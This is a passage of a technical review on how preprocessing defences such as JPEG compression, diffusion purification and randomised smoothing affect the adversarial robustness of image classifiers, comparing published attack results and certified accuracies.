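| Pipeline with JPEG | Budget | Clean accuracy | Attack ignores JPEG | Attack goes through JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIELD, ImageNet | 16/255 | 63.3% | 38.1% | 1.7% |
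| ResNet50, Imagenette, 10 steps | 4/255 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 29.0% |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette, 10 steps | 4/255 | 99.8% | 89.5% | 11.4% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet, 10 steps | 4/255 | 70.3% | 65.7% | 5.2% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet, 400 steps | 4/255 | 71.0% | – | 0.3% |

The 400-step attack in *Keep It Real* left 1.44% accuracy at a budget of 2/255. Therefore, about 98% of the images that the pipeline labelled correctly had a boundary within two colour levels. This rules out useful protection at the usual budgets. It doesn't show whether JPEG moved the boundary slightly, say from half a level away to one level or the reverse, because ordinary networks also lose nearly all their accuracy at 2/255.

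*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* comes closest to measuring the smallest change. It includes results for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, two attacks that search for a minimal L2 change, but JPEG had opposite effects under them. For changes with an L2 length of up to 4, adding JPEG reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 94.4% to 51.8% under Carlini-Wagner and raised it from 54.1% to 89.2% under DeepFool.

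Neither of the two attacks meant to minimise the length of the change came near the smallest change that would fool the classifier. Without JPEG, iterated FGSM cut accuracy to 11.1% at a budget of 2/255, which limits the L2 length of a change to a 224 by 224 colour image to about 3.0. If the lengths are on the same colour scale, iterated FGSM fooled the classifier on most images with shorter changes than those two attacks used.

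With JPEG in place, accuracy under iterated FGSM at 2/255 was 42.3%. By that measure JPEG helps. Accuracy under attack also rose from 26.7% at quality 95 to 45.1% at quality 10, the opposite of the trend in the slices. At quality 5, both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack fell. But these attacks took only ten steps, and more steps removed nearly all of JPEG's apparent protection on ImageNet. Much of the rise may come from compression making adversarial examples harder for the attack to find.

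Repeated compression shows that such gains can be misleading. Räber, Plesner and colleagues found that compressing each image five times raised accuracy at 8/255 to over 90%, from about 21% with one pass. After the first pass, the pattern strengths are already close to their rounded values, so further passes at the same setting change the image little. The boundary of the five-pass pipeline should therefore be close to that of the one-pass pipeline. The gradient does change, because it has to pass through five approximations. *Keep It Real* later attributed most of this robustness to gradient masking, because attacks that used fewer passes to compute the gradient did much better.

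### Compression that invents detail

Some neural image compressors withstand attack better than JPEG. Räber, Aczel and colleagues attribute this to realism, meaning that the compressor fills in plausible texture where it has discarded the original. With one adjustable compressor, accuracy after a 400-step attack at 4/255 was 19.22% on the realistic setting and 7.68% on the less realistic one. Clean accuracy was also higher on the realistic setting, at 62.02% compared with 46.14%, but that setting still kept a larger share of its clean accuracy under attack, 31% compared with 17%.

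They argue that this isn't gradient masking. Attacks using the compressor's real gradient did better than most attacks using a substitute, accuracy fell close to zero at 16/255, and doubling the steps from 200 to 400 barely helped the attacker. Another compressor, Hyperprior, failed such checks badly. With it, the classifier kept 78.92% accuracy after 400 steps, but replacing the compressor's gradient with random numbers made no difference, and an attack through an imitation network reduced accuracy to 0.98%.

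The evidence for realism is better than the evidence for JPEG, but it isn't conclusive. A defence can lose all its accuracy at large budgets and still mask its gradients at small ones, as *Ensemble everything everywhere* did. The loss surface was about six times more uneven with the adjustable compressor than without it, in both settings. Realism didn't make the surface more uneven, but an attacker may have trouble with the surface with or without realism.

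### Classifiers that are already robust

Evans and colleagues also tested six adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, again attacking after compression. Every model was less accurate than under ordinary attacks, by 6.8 to 8.8 points with FGSM and 4.5 to 8.2 points with PGD. For example, DMAT, which had 75.22% clean accuracy, kept 41.24% under PGD alone and 36.74% under PGD after JPEG. If compression moved boundaries away from the images, it might be expected to help these classifiers too.

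They interpret this as decision space reduction that persists after adversarial training, but they don't report these models' accuracy on compressed images without an attack. If JPEG alone lowered each model's accuracy by 5 to 9 points, that could explain the whole drop. A loss of that size would not be unusual, since JPEG alone lowered the accuracy of their four ImageNet models by 9 to 14 points, although at a lower quality setting.

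In Chen and colleagues' experiments, rounding to two levels reduced an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy by 12.7 points and its accuracy under attack by 11.2, so the two losses nearly matched. Rounding to 16 levels hardly changed clean accuracy and raised accuracy under attack by 1.6 points.

*Keep It Real* put its realistic compressor, which had appeared to protect an ordinary network, in front of eleven leading robust models from RobustBench, and accuracy fell for every one. A researcher could find out how much of this drop comes from a change in the boundary by comparing adversarial distances with and without compression, using only the images that each model labels correctly in both cases.

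## How much robustness is left when a random defence's randomness is fixed?

On CIFAR-10, one standard attack on a diffusion purifier leaves 71.9% accuracy when the attacker doesn't know which random numbers the purifier will use, and 23.7% when the attacker does. Researchers disagree about which figure measures robustness.

### One boundary for every random draw

A random preprocessing step uses new random numbers each time it runs. Fixing one set of numbers, called a draw, makes the step a deterministic function and gives the pipeline a fixed decision boundary. Different draws give different boundaries, so an image that lies between them gets different labels on different runs.

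In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) work through an example with a single input number. The values in one class are centred on −1 and those in the other on +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier switches class at 0. The defence adds a random number θ, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, to the input, so the pipeline switches class at −θ. This boundary varies from run to run and is at −1 on average.

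This hurts clean accuracy, and the defender has two ways to repair the damage. Retraining the classifier on shifted inputs brings the average boundary back to 0. Taking a majority vote over many runs then removes the jumping, which leaves a single boundary at 0, exactly where it was without the defence. These are the results when an attacker can move the input by up to 1:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Still correct under attack, among inputs correct before it | Correct before and under attack, among all inputs |
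|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random shift, same classifier | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Random shift, retrained classifier | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Random shift, retrained classifier, majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column. By that measure, the random shift helps, but the benefit shrinks as the classifier learns to ignore the shift, and it disappears when the vote is used. They prove that this trade-off always holds in their setting, and they explain it by arguing that the randomness protects the classifier only by causing it to make mistakes.

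The last column, which follows from their formulas, shows that half of all inputs withstand the attack in every row, so the random shift protected no additional inputs. It only caused mistakes on clean inputs, and the third column leaves those mistakes out. With a smaller attack budget of 0.5, the shift lowers the share of inputs that withstand the attack from 69.1% to 60.9%, or to 63.8% after retraining.

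Gao and colleagues found the same trade-off with images. They applied up to six of BaRT's random transformations to Imagenette photographs, gave the attack a budget of 8/255, and classified each image by a vote over 500 runs. Training the classifier on transformed images raised its clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack then succeeded almost every time. Training on noisy images also made Gaussian noise a much weaker defence.

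Gao and colleagues found that many random defences can be broken without a special attack. Earlier researchers had broken five defences by averaging gradients over many draws at each step (EOT). Gao and colleagues repeated those attacks with one gradient per step, in most cases with smaller steps or more of them, and still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images. Each PGD step uses a new draw, so the attack already does some averaging across steps. Averaging within each step helped only when the defence was very random. Against heavy Gaussian noise, 100 steps with ten draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each.

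A random defence could avoid the trade-off if its randomness changed the classifier's predictions on attacked images but not on clean ones. Diffusion purifiers are the obvious candidates, because they return images close to ordinary photographs and the classifier needs no retraining.

### Adding noise and taking it away

DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, processes a CIFAR-10 image as follows:

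1. It adds a little Gaussian noise to the image 100 times. Each step computes x_t = √α_t · x_{t−1} + √(1 − α_t) · ε_t, where α_t is slightly below 1 and ε_t is new noise.
2. A trained network estimates the noise in the result. The purifier subtracts a small part of this estimate and adds a smaller amount of new noise.
3. It repeats the second step until it has taken 100 denoising steps, and passes the image to the classifier.

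The added noise is meant to hide the attacker's change, and the denoising is meant to restore a realistic image. After the noise is added, a CIFAR-10 image is at an L2 distance of about 9 from the original, while the attacker's change has an L2 length of at most 1.74 at the usual L-infinity budget. Adding the noise and removing it takes about 200 sets of 3,072 random numbers, or roughly 600,000. To fix the randomness, a researcher uses the same random numbers during the attack and the test.

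Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, recount how estimates of DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as the attacks changed:

| Accuracy under attack | How the researchers attacked |
|---|---|
| 70.64% | The original test: AutoAttack with approximate gradients |
| 46.84% | PGD with exact gradients, averaged over draws |
| 45.83% | A separate re-test by another group |
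| 16.8% | The attack and the test used the same draws |

The first drop, of nearly 24 points, occurred for the usual reason that a better attack replaced a weak one. The last drop came instead from a change in what the attacker knows.

### Purified images end up farther from the original

Liu and Wei found that purification moved attacked images further from the clean originals, although people often describe it as moving them back. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD and compared them with the originals before and after purification. The average L2 distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64, and the largest change to any single colour value rose from 0.03 to 0.32. The purified images also looked less like the originals, with SSIM falling from 0.965 to 0.796.

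The attack had little to do with this. After purification, images with random noise of length 1.00 were 3.60 from the originals, almost as far as the attacked images. Purification brought images closer to the originals only when the noise was much larger. For example, it reduced a distance of 4.0 to 3.8. The purifier redraws fine details using its own random numbers, and that alone moves an image by about 3.6.

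Such a move can be harmless. A classifier may keep its label when an image moves by 3.6 in most directions, but change it when the image moves by 0.25 in a particular direction. The distance to the clean image therefore doesn't show how robust the classifier is.

Liu and Wei's results count against another explanation, that purified images are safe because they resemble clean ones as a group. They measured resemblance with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. One of their purifiers skips the first stage and only denoises. Lengthening its denoising from 20 steps to 150 made the images less like clean ones, raising the distance from 0.150 to 0.201, but accuracy under attack, with the draw fixed, rose from 3.5% to 43.0%.

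How the purifier treats two similar images under the same draw did matter. Liu and Wei first purified one clean image many times with different draws, and the results lay about 3.28 from their centre. They then took many slightly different versions of the image, which lay about 1.00 from their centre, and purified them all with one draw. The purified versions lay only 0.24 from their centre. They calculated that the draw accounts for about 170 times as much of the variance in the output as small changes to the input do.

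When the random draw is fixed, the purifier sends the clean image to an anchor point that may be far away, and shrinks the neighbourhood around that image to about a quarter of its size. A new draw changes the anchor point.

### Attacks with the draw fixed

Liu and Wei attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 200 ImageNet images at 4/255. They lacked the computing resources to calculate the gradient through the purifier on ImageNet, so they approximated it with BPDA.

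| Data and attack | Clean accuracy | New draws, one per step | New draws, averaged over 15 | Same draw in attack and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 86.0% | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, BPDA | 67.2% | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

Liu and Wei emphasise the drops from 71.9% to 23.7% and from 63.7% to 29.5%. Accuracy under the averaged attack is a fairer starting point, because that attack has been standard against random defences since 2018. Measured from there, the drops are still large, at 35.6 and 29.5 points.

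Even the averaged attack seems to have been weak. Its changes had a mean L2 length of 1.19, when the maximum possible was 1.74. That is not much more than the 1.00 for random noise within the same budget. Each of the attack's 40 steps could move a value by only a thirtieth of the budget, so the image changed little when the gradients at different steps pointed in different directions. More steps or larger ones would probably have lowered the accuracy below 59.3%. Other researchers had already reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 46% without fixing its draws.

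The fixed-draw figures are also upper bounds. The ImageNet figure is probably looser, because a diffusion model changes images too much for the usual stand-in to give good gradients. The CIFAR-10 attack used the real gradient, but a single kind of attack with 40 steps is a modest test.

Some protection seems to remain. An ordinary classifier has almost no accuracy at 8/255, so 23.7% would be a real gain if stronger attacks confirmed it. But the purifier lowers the classifier's accuracy on these clean images from 94.8% to about 86%, and that 9-point loss makes it hard to call the result a robust boundary at comparable clean accuracy.

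### Predicting accuracy from the contraction rate

Liu and Wei propose that the remaining robustness comes from contraction. For a change η to a clean image x, and with the same draw used both times, the contraction rate is

‖T(x + η) − T(x)‖ / ‖η‖

They average this rate over random changes, which takes no gradients, and use it to predict accuracy under attack:

1. Measure the purifier's average contraction rate, c.
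2. Purify each test image and find the base classifier's adversarial distance r at the resulting anchor point. If the classifier mislabels the anchor point, r is zero.
3. Multiply the attacker's budget ε by c to get the budget that is left after purification.
4. The predicted accuracy is the share of images for which r is greater than c · ε.

For the full purifier, c is 0.231, so a budget of 8 colour levels shrinks to about 1.8. Liu and Wei compared three purifiers, one of which (DDIM) adds no new noise while denoising:

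| Purifier | Contraction rate | Budget after purification | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy, draw fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds noise, then denoises | 0.231 | 1.8/255 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Only denoises | 0.195 | 1.6/255 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| Denoises without new noise (DDIM) | 0.281 | 2.2/255 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions are close and rank the three purifiers correctly. The rule also explains why longer purification helps. Increasing the full purifier's steps in each direction from 10 to 150 lowered its contraction rate from 0.552 to 0.201 and raised its accuracy under attack from 0.1% to 35.3%. Across all the settings, accuracy followed a single S-shaped curve. Liu and Wei attribute this shape to the base classifier, whose adversarial distances form a bell curve plus a cluster at zero from misclassified images.

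The rule resembles the guarantee r/L but uses the average contraction rate instead of the largest. An attacker can look for the directions that the purifier shrinks least, so the rule can only predict robustness, not guarantee it. The two largest errors in the table are both overestimates, which is consistent with this weakness. The rule also mixes norms, since the contraction rates appear to describe L2 lengths while the budget is in L-infinity.

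The rule has not passed a test on ImageNet. Liu and Wei predict accuracies there of 42.2% for the standard purifier, 38.0% for a second and 0.5% for a third, and leave it to others to check these figures with full attacks. Their own BPDA attack had already reduced accuracy on a similar ImageNet pipeline to 29.5%. The two set-ups differ somewhat, with clean accuracies of 73.6% and 68.5%, but a weak attack like BPDA should not push accuracy 13 points below the rule's prediction.

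### Which changes the purifier removes

Denoising causes most of the contraction. Adding noise moves an image and its attacked copy by the same amount when the draw is fixed, and shrinks the difference between them by at most about a tenth.

Denoising follows the score, which is the direction in which images become more probable most quickly. Liu and Wei first analyse data with a Gaussian distribution, where the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the data have variance σ² along some direction. A small step of size h along the score multiplies any change in that direction by

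1 − h/σ²

With a step size of 0.001, each step keeps 99.9% of a change along a direction with variance 1, and 100 steps keep about 90%. Along a direction with variance 0.01, each step keeps 90%, and after 100 steps almost nothing is left. Denoising therefore preserves most of a change along high-variance directions of the data and erases changes along low-variance ones.

If photographs lie near a manifold with a few dozen dimensions, nearly all of the 3,072 directions at a CIFAR-10 image point off it, and the purifier shrinks changes in those directions. Liu and Wei's measurements fit this account. They followed a random change through the denoising and found that the early steps shrank it strongly and the later steps shrank it less and less, because most of what remained lay along the manifold. But the change did not shrink over the steps as the Gaussian calculation predicts, so the calculation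 explains the tendency but not the exact rates.

This is the projection argument applied to a trained network, which can follow a curved manifold. The same limit applies, because the network leaves much of any change along the manifold in place.

### Why an attack on one draw misses another

Suppose the pipeline's boundary for one draw is flat and lies at distance d from the image. A change of length s crosses it only if the cosine of the angle between the change and the shortest route to the boundary exceeds d/s. The successful directions form a round patch on a sphere, which Liu and Wei call a hyperspherical cap. For example, if the boundary is 0.25 away and the change has length 0.5, the attack succeeds when the change points less than 60 degrees away from the shortest route.

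Each draw has its own cap, and the caps point in very different directions. Liu and Wei compared attacks on the same images under two different draws and found a mean cosine of 0.08. When they made adversarial images for one draw and tested them under another, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.4%. Averaging over 15 draws raised the cosine with the fixed-draw attack to 0.17, which is still an angle of about 80 degrees. Across the attacks they tried, accuracy fell as the cosine rose.

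They checked the cap model on the base classifier, which has no randomness. For each of 1,000 images, they started with a random change and gradually rotated it towards an adversarial one, keeping its length fixed. Accuracy typically fell from 75% to 25% over about a ninth of the rotation. The cap model predicts a sharp drop like this. But any region that is roughly symmetrical around the adversarial direction would produce one, whether its boundary is flat or curved, because random directions in 3,072 dimensions are all nearly perpendicular to the adversarial direction.

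The cosine doesn't fully explain an attack's damage either, because attacks made with the wrong draw did more damage than random changes with the same cosine to the fixed-draw attack. Liu and Wei take this as a sign that attacks exploit curves in the boundary. It could also mean that different draws share some weak directions. None of their attacks had a cosine between 0.2 and 1, so it is unknown how quickly accuracy falls as the cosine rises through that range.

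### Should the attacker know the draw?

Liu and Wei divide a random defence's accuracy under attack into two parts. They count the accuracy with the random draw fixed as genuine robustness and attribute the rest, which they call the residual, to gradient masking. On CIFAR-10 the residual is 48.2 points under plain PGD and 35.6 under averaged PGD. It depends on the attack as well as the defence, because it is whatever the attack failed to remove.

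They object that the averaged attack is a transfer attack, built against one function and tested on another. It looks for a change that lowers the average score over all draws, but the test runs the purifier once, with one draw. Liu and colleagues, who obtained the 16.8% figure, independently argued for fixing the draw.

The objection is that a real attacker faces this mismatch too. A deployed purifier can generate its random numbers after the image arrives, so the attacker can't tailor the image to the draw that will be used. Fixing the draw gives the attacker information that doesn't exist yet at the time of the attack. Without that information, an attacker should look for a change that works on as many draws as possible.

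A small example shows that the difference can be real. Suppose a purifier has 16 equally likely draws. Each puts the boundary 0.25 from the image in a different direction, and the 16 directions are at right angles to one another. An attacker who knows the draw needs a change of length 0.25. An attacker who doesn't know it has to move 0.25 in all 16 directions at once to be sure of success, which takes a change of length 1.0. The change has to be larger because it must defeat every draw, not because of gradient masking, since no gradient is missing or misleading.

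The same reasoning gives a rough figure for diffusion. If the boundaries were flat and equally distant, and the directions of the shortest paths to any two of them had a cosine of 0.08, a change would need to be about 3.5 times as long to cross nearly all of them as to cross a single known boundary. In Gao and colleagues' one-number example, by contrast, every draw's boundary lies in the same direction, so keeping the draw secret doesn't help the defender.

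The residual therefore combines a real difficulty for the attacker with the shortcomings of a particular attack, and Liu and Wei's definition doesn't separate the two. There is good evidence that the shortcomings are large. Liu and Wei's averaged attack used little of its budget, and others had reached about 46% on CIFAR-10. The transfer attack by Wang and colleagues also fooled DiffPure on most images without knowing its random draws.

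Secrecy also loses much of its value if the attacker can try again. An image that fools the purifier on only 20% of draws has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Gao and colleagues accept that randomness hinders attackers who can make few queries or know little about the transformations, but add that an attacker may be able to work out the transformations from a system's answers.

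The fixed-draw test tells us more about what preprocessing does to the boundary, because it compares one definite boundary with another and gives the attack an exact gradient to follow. Accuracy with new draws is the right measure of risk for a system that purifies each image once and allows no second attempt, provided that the attack is much stronger than Liu and Wei's. A study that reported both, and ran the averaged attack until more steps and more draws stopped helping, would show how much of the residual robustness is real.

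### A newer purifier with more noise

Defenders have continued to report higher accuracies measured with new random draws. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) set out to use more noise than DiffPure. On CIFAR-10, they add noise with a standard deviation of 16, many times the whole range of colour values, so very little of the image survives. To recover the right image, the early denoising steps pull the result towards a target near the input. The target is the input plus a random offset with a length between 0.75 and 1.0. The purifier also adds some new noise during denoising.

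Pulling the result towards the input is risky because the input may be an attacked image. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the pull on until the end of purification, accuracy under attack was close to zero because the purifier rebuilt the attacker's change. They therefore stop the pull partway. They also prove that, with a strong enough pull, the result probably stays close to the input. This closeness helps clean accuracy but does not guarantee a minimum adversarial distance.

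On ImageNet, NADD had 76.23% clean accuracy and 44.23% under AutoAttack at 4/255, which Nguyen and colleagues call a record. The best earlier purifier in their comparison had 42.15%, a figure they took from its own paper. They tested 512 images, which gives a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the lead of 2.1 points could be due to chance. The adversarially trained networks in the comparison date from 2019 to 2021, and the best of them had 39.11%.

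AutoAttack was also the easier of the two main tests that Nguyen and colleagues ran. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, NADD had 71.09% accuracy under AutoAttack and 59.52% under 200 steps of PGD with gradients averaged over 20 draws. The gap was larger for DiffPure, which had 63.06% and 46.84%. For ImageNet, they report only AutoAttack results. A gap the size of NADD's on CIFAR-10 would lower the 44.23% to about 33%.

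Nguyen and colleagues state that NADD does not rely on obscuring its gradients, but they also conjecture that noise helps by misleading attackers who depend on estimates from the diffusion model. If so, part of the gain would belong to what Liu and Wei call the residual. Nguyen and colleagues did not fix the random draws, and they leave attacks designed against NADD to future work. A fixed-draw test should be practical because NADD takes about one second per ImageNet image and needs only 29 steps, few enough for an attacker to compute the exact gradient.

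## Can a preprocessing step provably move the boundary away?

A preprocessing step can provably move the boundary away for many images and small L2 changes. In randomised smoothing, the defender adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the classifier's most common prediction. This method can use the same diffusion models as purification, but it also comes with a theorem that gives each image a minimum adversarial distance. Apart from a small, known chance of error, no future attack can find a boundary closer than that.

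### Voting on noisy copies

For each copy, the defender draws independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ for every colour value. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that the base classifier f gives most often:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + δ) = c), where δ is the noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker has to move x to change this label. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. Then g keeps its label under every change with an L2 length below

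R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. In practice, Cohen and colleagues assume that all the remaining votes go to the runner-up, which simplifies the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.25 and a p_A of at least 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is at least 2.33, so the certified radius R is at least 0.58. R falls to 0.21 when p_A is 0.80 and to zero when p_A is 0.50.

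An attacker's change moves the whole cloud of noisy copies without altering its shape, so the old and new clouds overlap. The proof considers the worst case for this overlap. Among all classifiers that give the right class a share p_A of the votes at x, that class loses votes fastest when it occupies the side the cloud is moving away from, behind a flat boundary at right angles to the change. That boundary lies σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) from x, and the attacker wins half the votes only when the centre of the cloud reaches it. In the example with p_A = 0.99, a change of length 0.25 leaves the right class at least 91% of the votes, and a change of 0.5 leaves it at least 63%.

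The theorem assumes nothing about f and, unlike the earlier r/L guarantee, doesn't need a preprocessor that shrinks changes. The protection comes from the vote, because each class's share can change only gradually as the cloud moves.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
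3. From the count, calculate a value that p_A exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the value is above one half, use it in the formula for R. Otherwise, abstain.

Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. With 10,000 copies, the limit falls to 3.2σ. Certifying larger radii therefore takes more noise, which makes images harder to recognise.

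### A denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier

Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images, so their results don't isolate the effect of preprocessing. Without such training, the method hardly works. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) tried it on an ordinary ResNet-50 for ImageNet and got a certified accuracy of 4% at a radius of 0.5, meaning that g labelled 4% of test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. Ordinary classifiers rarely recognise images with this much noise, so they seldom give the right class to a clear majority of an image's noisy copies.

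Salman and colleagues therefore trained a denoiser D to clean up each noisy copy before passing it to f. This raised certified accuracy to 33% at radius 0.5 without changing f. They trained D both to reproduce the clean image and to make f give the denoised image the same label as the clean one. When they had access only to f's outputs, they trained D with other classifiers in place of f and still reached 31%.

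The theorem carries over because it treats D and f together as the base classifier. Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder failed because attackers found changes it did not remove. The denoiser, by contrast, only has to remove noise that the defender added, not the attacker's change. If the denoiser does this badly, the vote becomes closer and the certified radius shrinks, but the certificates stay valid.

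Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a ready-made diffusion model:

1. Add noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Find the diffusion step t with the same noise level, which is where σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t. Here α_t measures how much of the original image is left at step t. Multiply the noisy image by √α_t, as the model expects.
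3. Have the model estimate the clean image in a single pass.
4. Classify the estimate, and repeat the whole process for the vote.

Classifiers were more accurate on these single-pass estimates than on images from the full sequence of denoising steps. Carlini and colleagues suggest that every extra step adds new noise and so destroys information about the original image.

Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 71.1% at a radius of 0.5, although neither the diffusion model nor the classifier was trained further. Ordinary classifiers often have almost no accuracy against attacks of this size. The defence has therefore very probably moved the boundary from less than 0.5 to more than 0.5 away for most images.

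A certificate can prove that preprocessing moved the boundary away from an image, which attacks alone cannot do. The boundary has moved away if the certified radius with preprocessing is larger than a change that fools the classifier f without preprocessing. Checking this for a particular classifier would require the certified radius and the size of such a change for every test image.

### Certified accuracy since 2019

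These are certified accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent, at different L2 radii:

| Method | Classifier trained for the defence? | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Yes | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Salman and colleagues, 2020 | No | 33 | 14 | 6 | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | No | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |
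| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 | – |

Some of the progress comes from better classifiers. Carlini and colleagues used one that was trained on extra data and had 88.6% accuracy on clean images.

The first four rows also look better than any single classifier would, because they give the result for the best noise level at each radius. In Carlini and colleagues' results, the classifier with 71.1% at radius 0.5 had 82.8% clean accuracy but too little noise to certify anything at radius 1.0. The one with 29.5% at radius 2.0 had only 60.0% clean accuracy.

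Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, observe that a diffusion model misjudges the noise, so its estimate differs from the clean image. They search for the noise that makes this error most harmful and train the classifier on the results. Their ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, so the 74% has a standard error of about 4.4 points and its lead over 71.1% could be due to chance. The lead at radius 1.5 is too large to be due to chance, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, had already reached 53.0% there. On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% at radius 0.5 and 46.6% at 1.0. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% and 35.5% after training a larger classifier on denoised images.

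Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose a noise level separately for each image. An attacker might exploit this by altering the image so that the defence picks a worse noise level. To prevent this, they have one smoothed classifier vote on the noise level and a second vote on the label. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two chances of error add up. Sun and colleagues checked their proofs with the proof checker Lean.

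The advantage is that one classifier can cover a wide range of radii. In the ImageNet results of Sun and colleagues, a fixed σ of 0.5 certified more images than their method at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 (64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%), but none at 2.0, where their method certified 17.0%.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 84.3% on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 0.5. This radius covers fewer changes than an L2 radius of 0.5, because no change is longer in L2 than in L1. The method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network. A radius calculated this way is a guarantee only if it accounts for the approximation error.

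### Smoothing also shifts the boundary

A certificate doesn't by itself show that smoothing made a classifier more robust. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a two-class linear classifier leaves its boundary unchanged, so the certified radius at an input is the distance from that input to the original boundary.

Smoothing can move the boundary closer to the inputs of a class that occupies a bounded region. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) gives formulas for one-dimensional inputs. Suppose f assigns everything from −1 to 1 to class A and everything else to class B, and σ is 1. At the input 1, half the noisy copies fall above 1 and a few more fall below −1, so A gets slightly less than half the votes. The vote is even at about ±0.93, which is where the smoothed boundary lies. Smoothing therefore changes the class of an input at 0.95 without any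 attack, while B's inputs just outside the interval end up farther from the boundary.

If A's interval reaches less than about 0.67 on each side, A loses the vote even at the centre and its region disappears.

More dimensions make this worse, because noise with standard deviation σ has a length of about σ√D in D dimensions. If a class's region is a ball of smaller radius, most noisy copies land outside it even when they start from its centre. For a ball of radius 1, Mohapatra and colleagues find that the region disappears at σ = 0.651 in three dimensions and at 0.141 in fifty. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.25, the noise is about 14 long, so any class region that fits inside a ball of that radius would disappear. Classifiers still recognise most images with this much noise, so their class regions must extend much further than 14 in many directions.

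Mohapatra and colleagues also measured the effect on real classes. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on noisy images and smoothed them with the same noise level:

| σ | Accuracy on the worst class | Accuracy on the best class | Mean certified radius, correct images only | Mean certified radius, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
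| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

The mean over correctly labelled images keeps rising because the difficult images drop out of it. When misclassified images count as zero, the mean peaks around σ = 0.5 and then falls.

The accuracy gap between classes also widens, from 26 points at σ = 0.12 to 52 at σ = 1.00, where the smoothed classifier recognised 22% of cats but 68% of ships. Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the gap to compact class regions shrinking. Cats may also be harder to recognise in heavy noise, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Training on more noisy copies of each image narrowed the gap in some cases but did not close it. With 50 copies per image, accuracy on the worst class at σ = 0.50 fell to 0%.

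Without noise training, at least eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes had 0% accuracy at σ = 0.25, while the best had 72%. A denoiser should reduce this imbalance, since it returns images closer to those f was trained on, but overall clean accuracy still falls. Even the lightest noise that Carlini and colleagues used lowered their ImageNet classifier's clean accuracy by 5.8 percentage points.

### What the certificate covers

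The guarantee applies to the vote, not to a single noisy pass. If 80% of an image's noisy copies get the right label, the vote has a certified radius of 0.21 at σ = 0.25, but a single pass mislabels even the clean image one time in five. A diffusion purifier that runs once per image therefore gets no certificate from this theorem.

The guarantee covers an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the input, whereas a deployed system uses a limited number and abstains when the vote is too close. An attacker can therefore make the system abstain by bringing the vote close to even while staying within the certified radius. Close votes also occur without an attacker. On clean ImageNet images, the system of Cohen and colleagues abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

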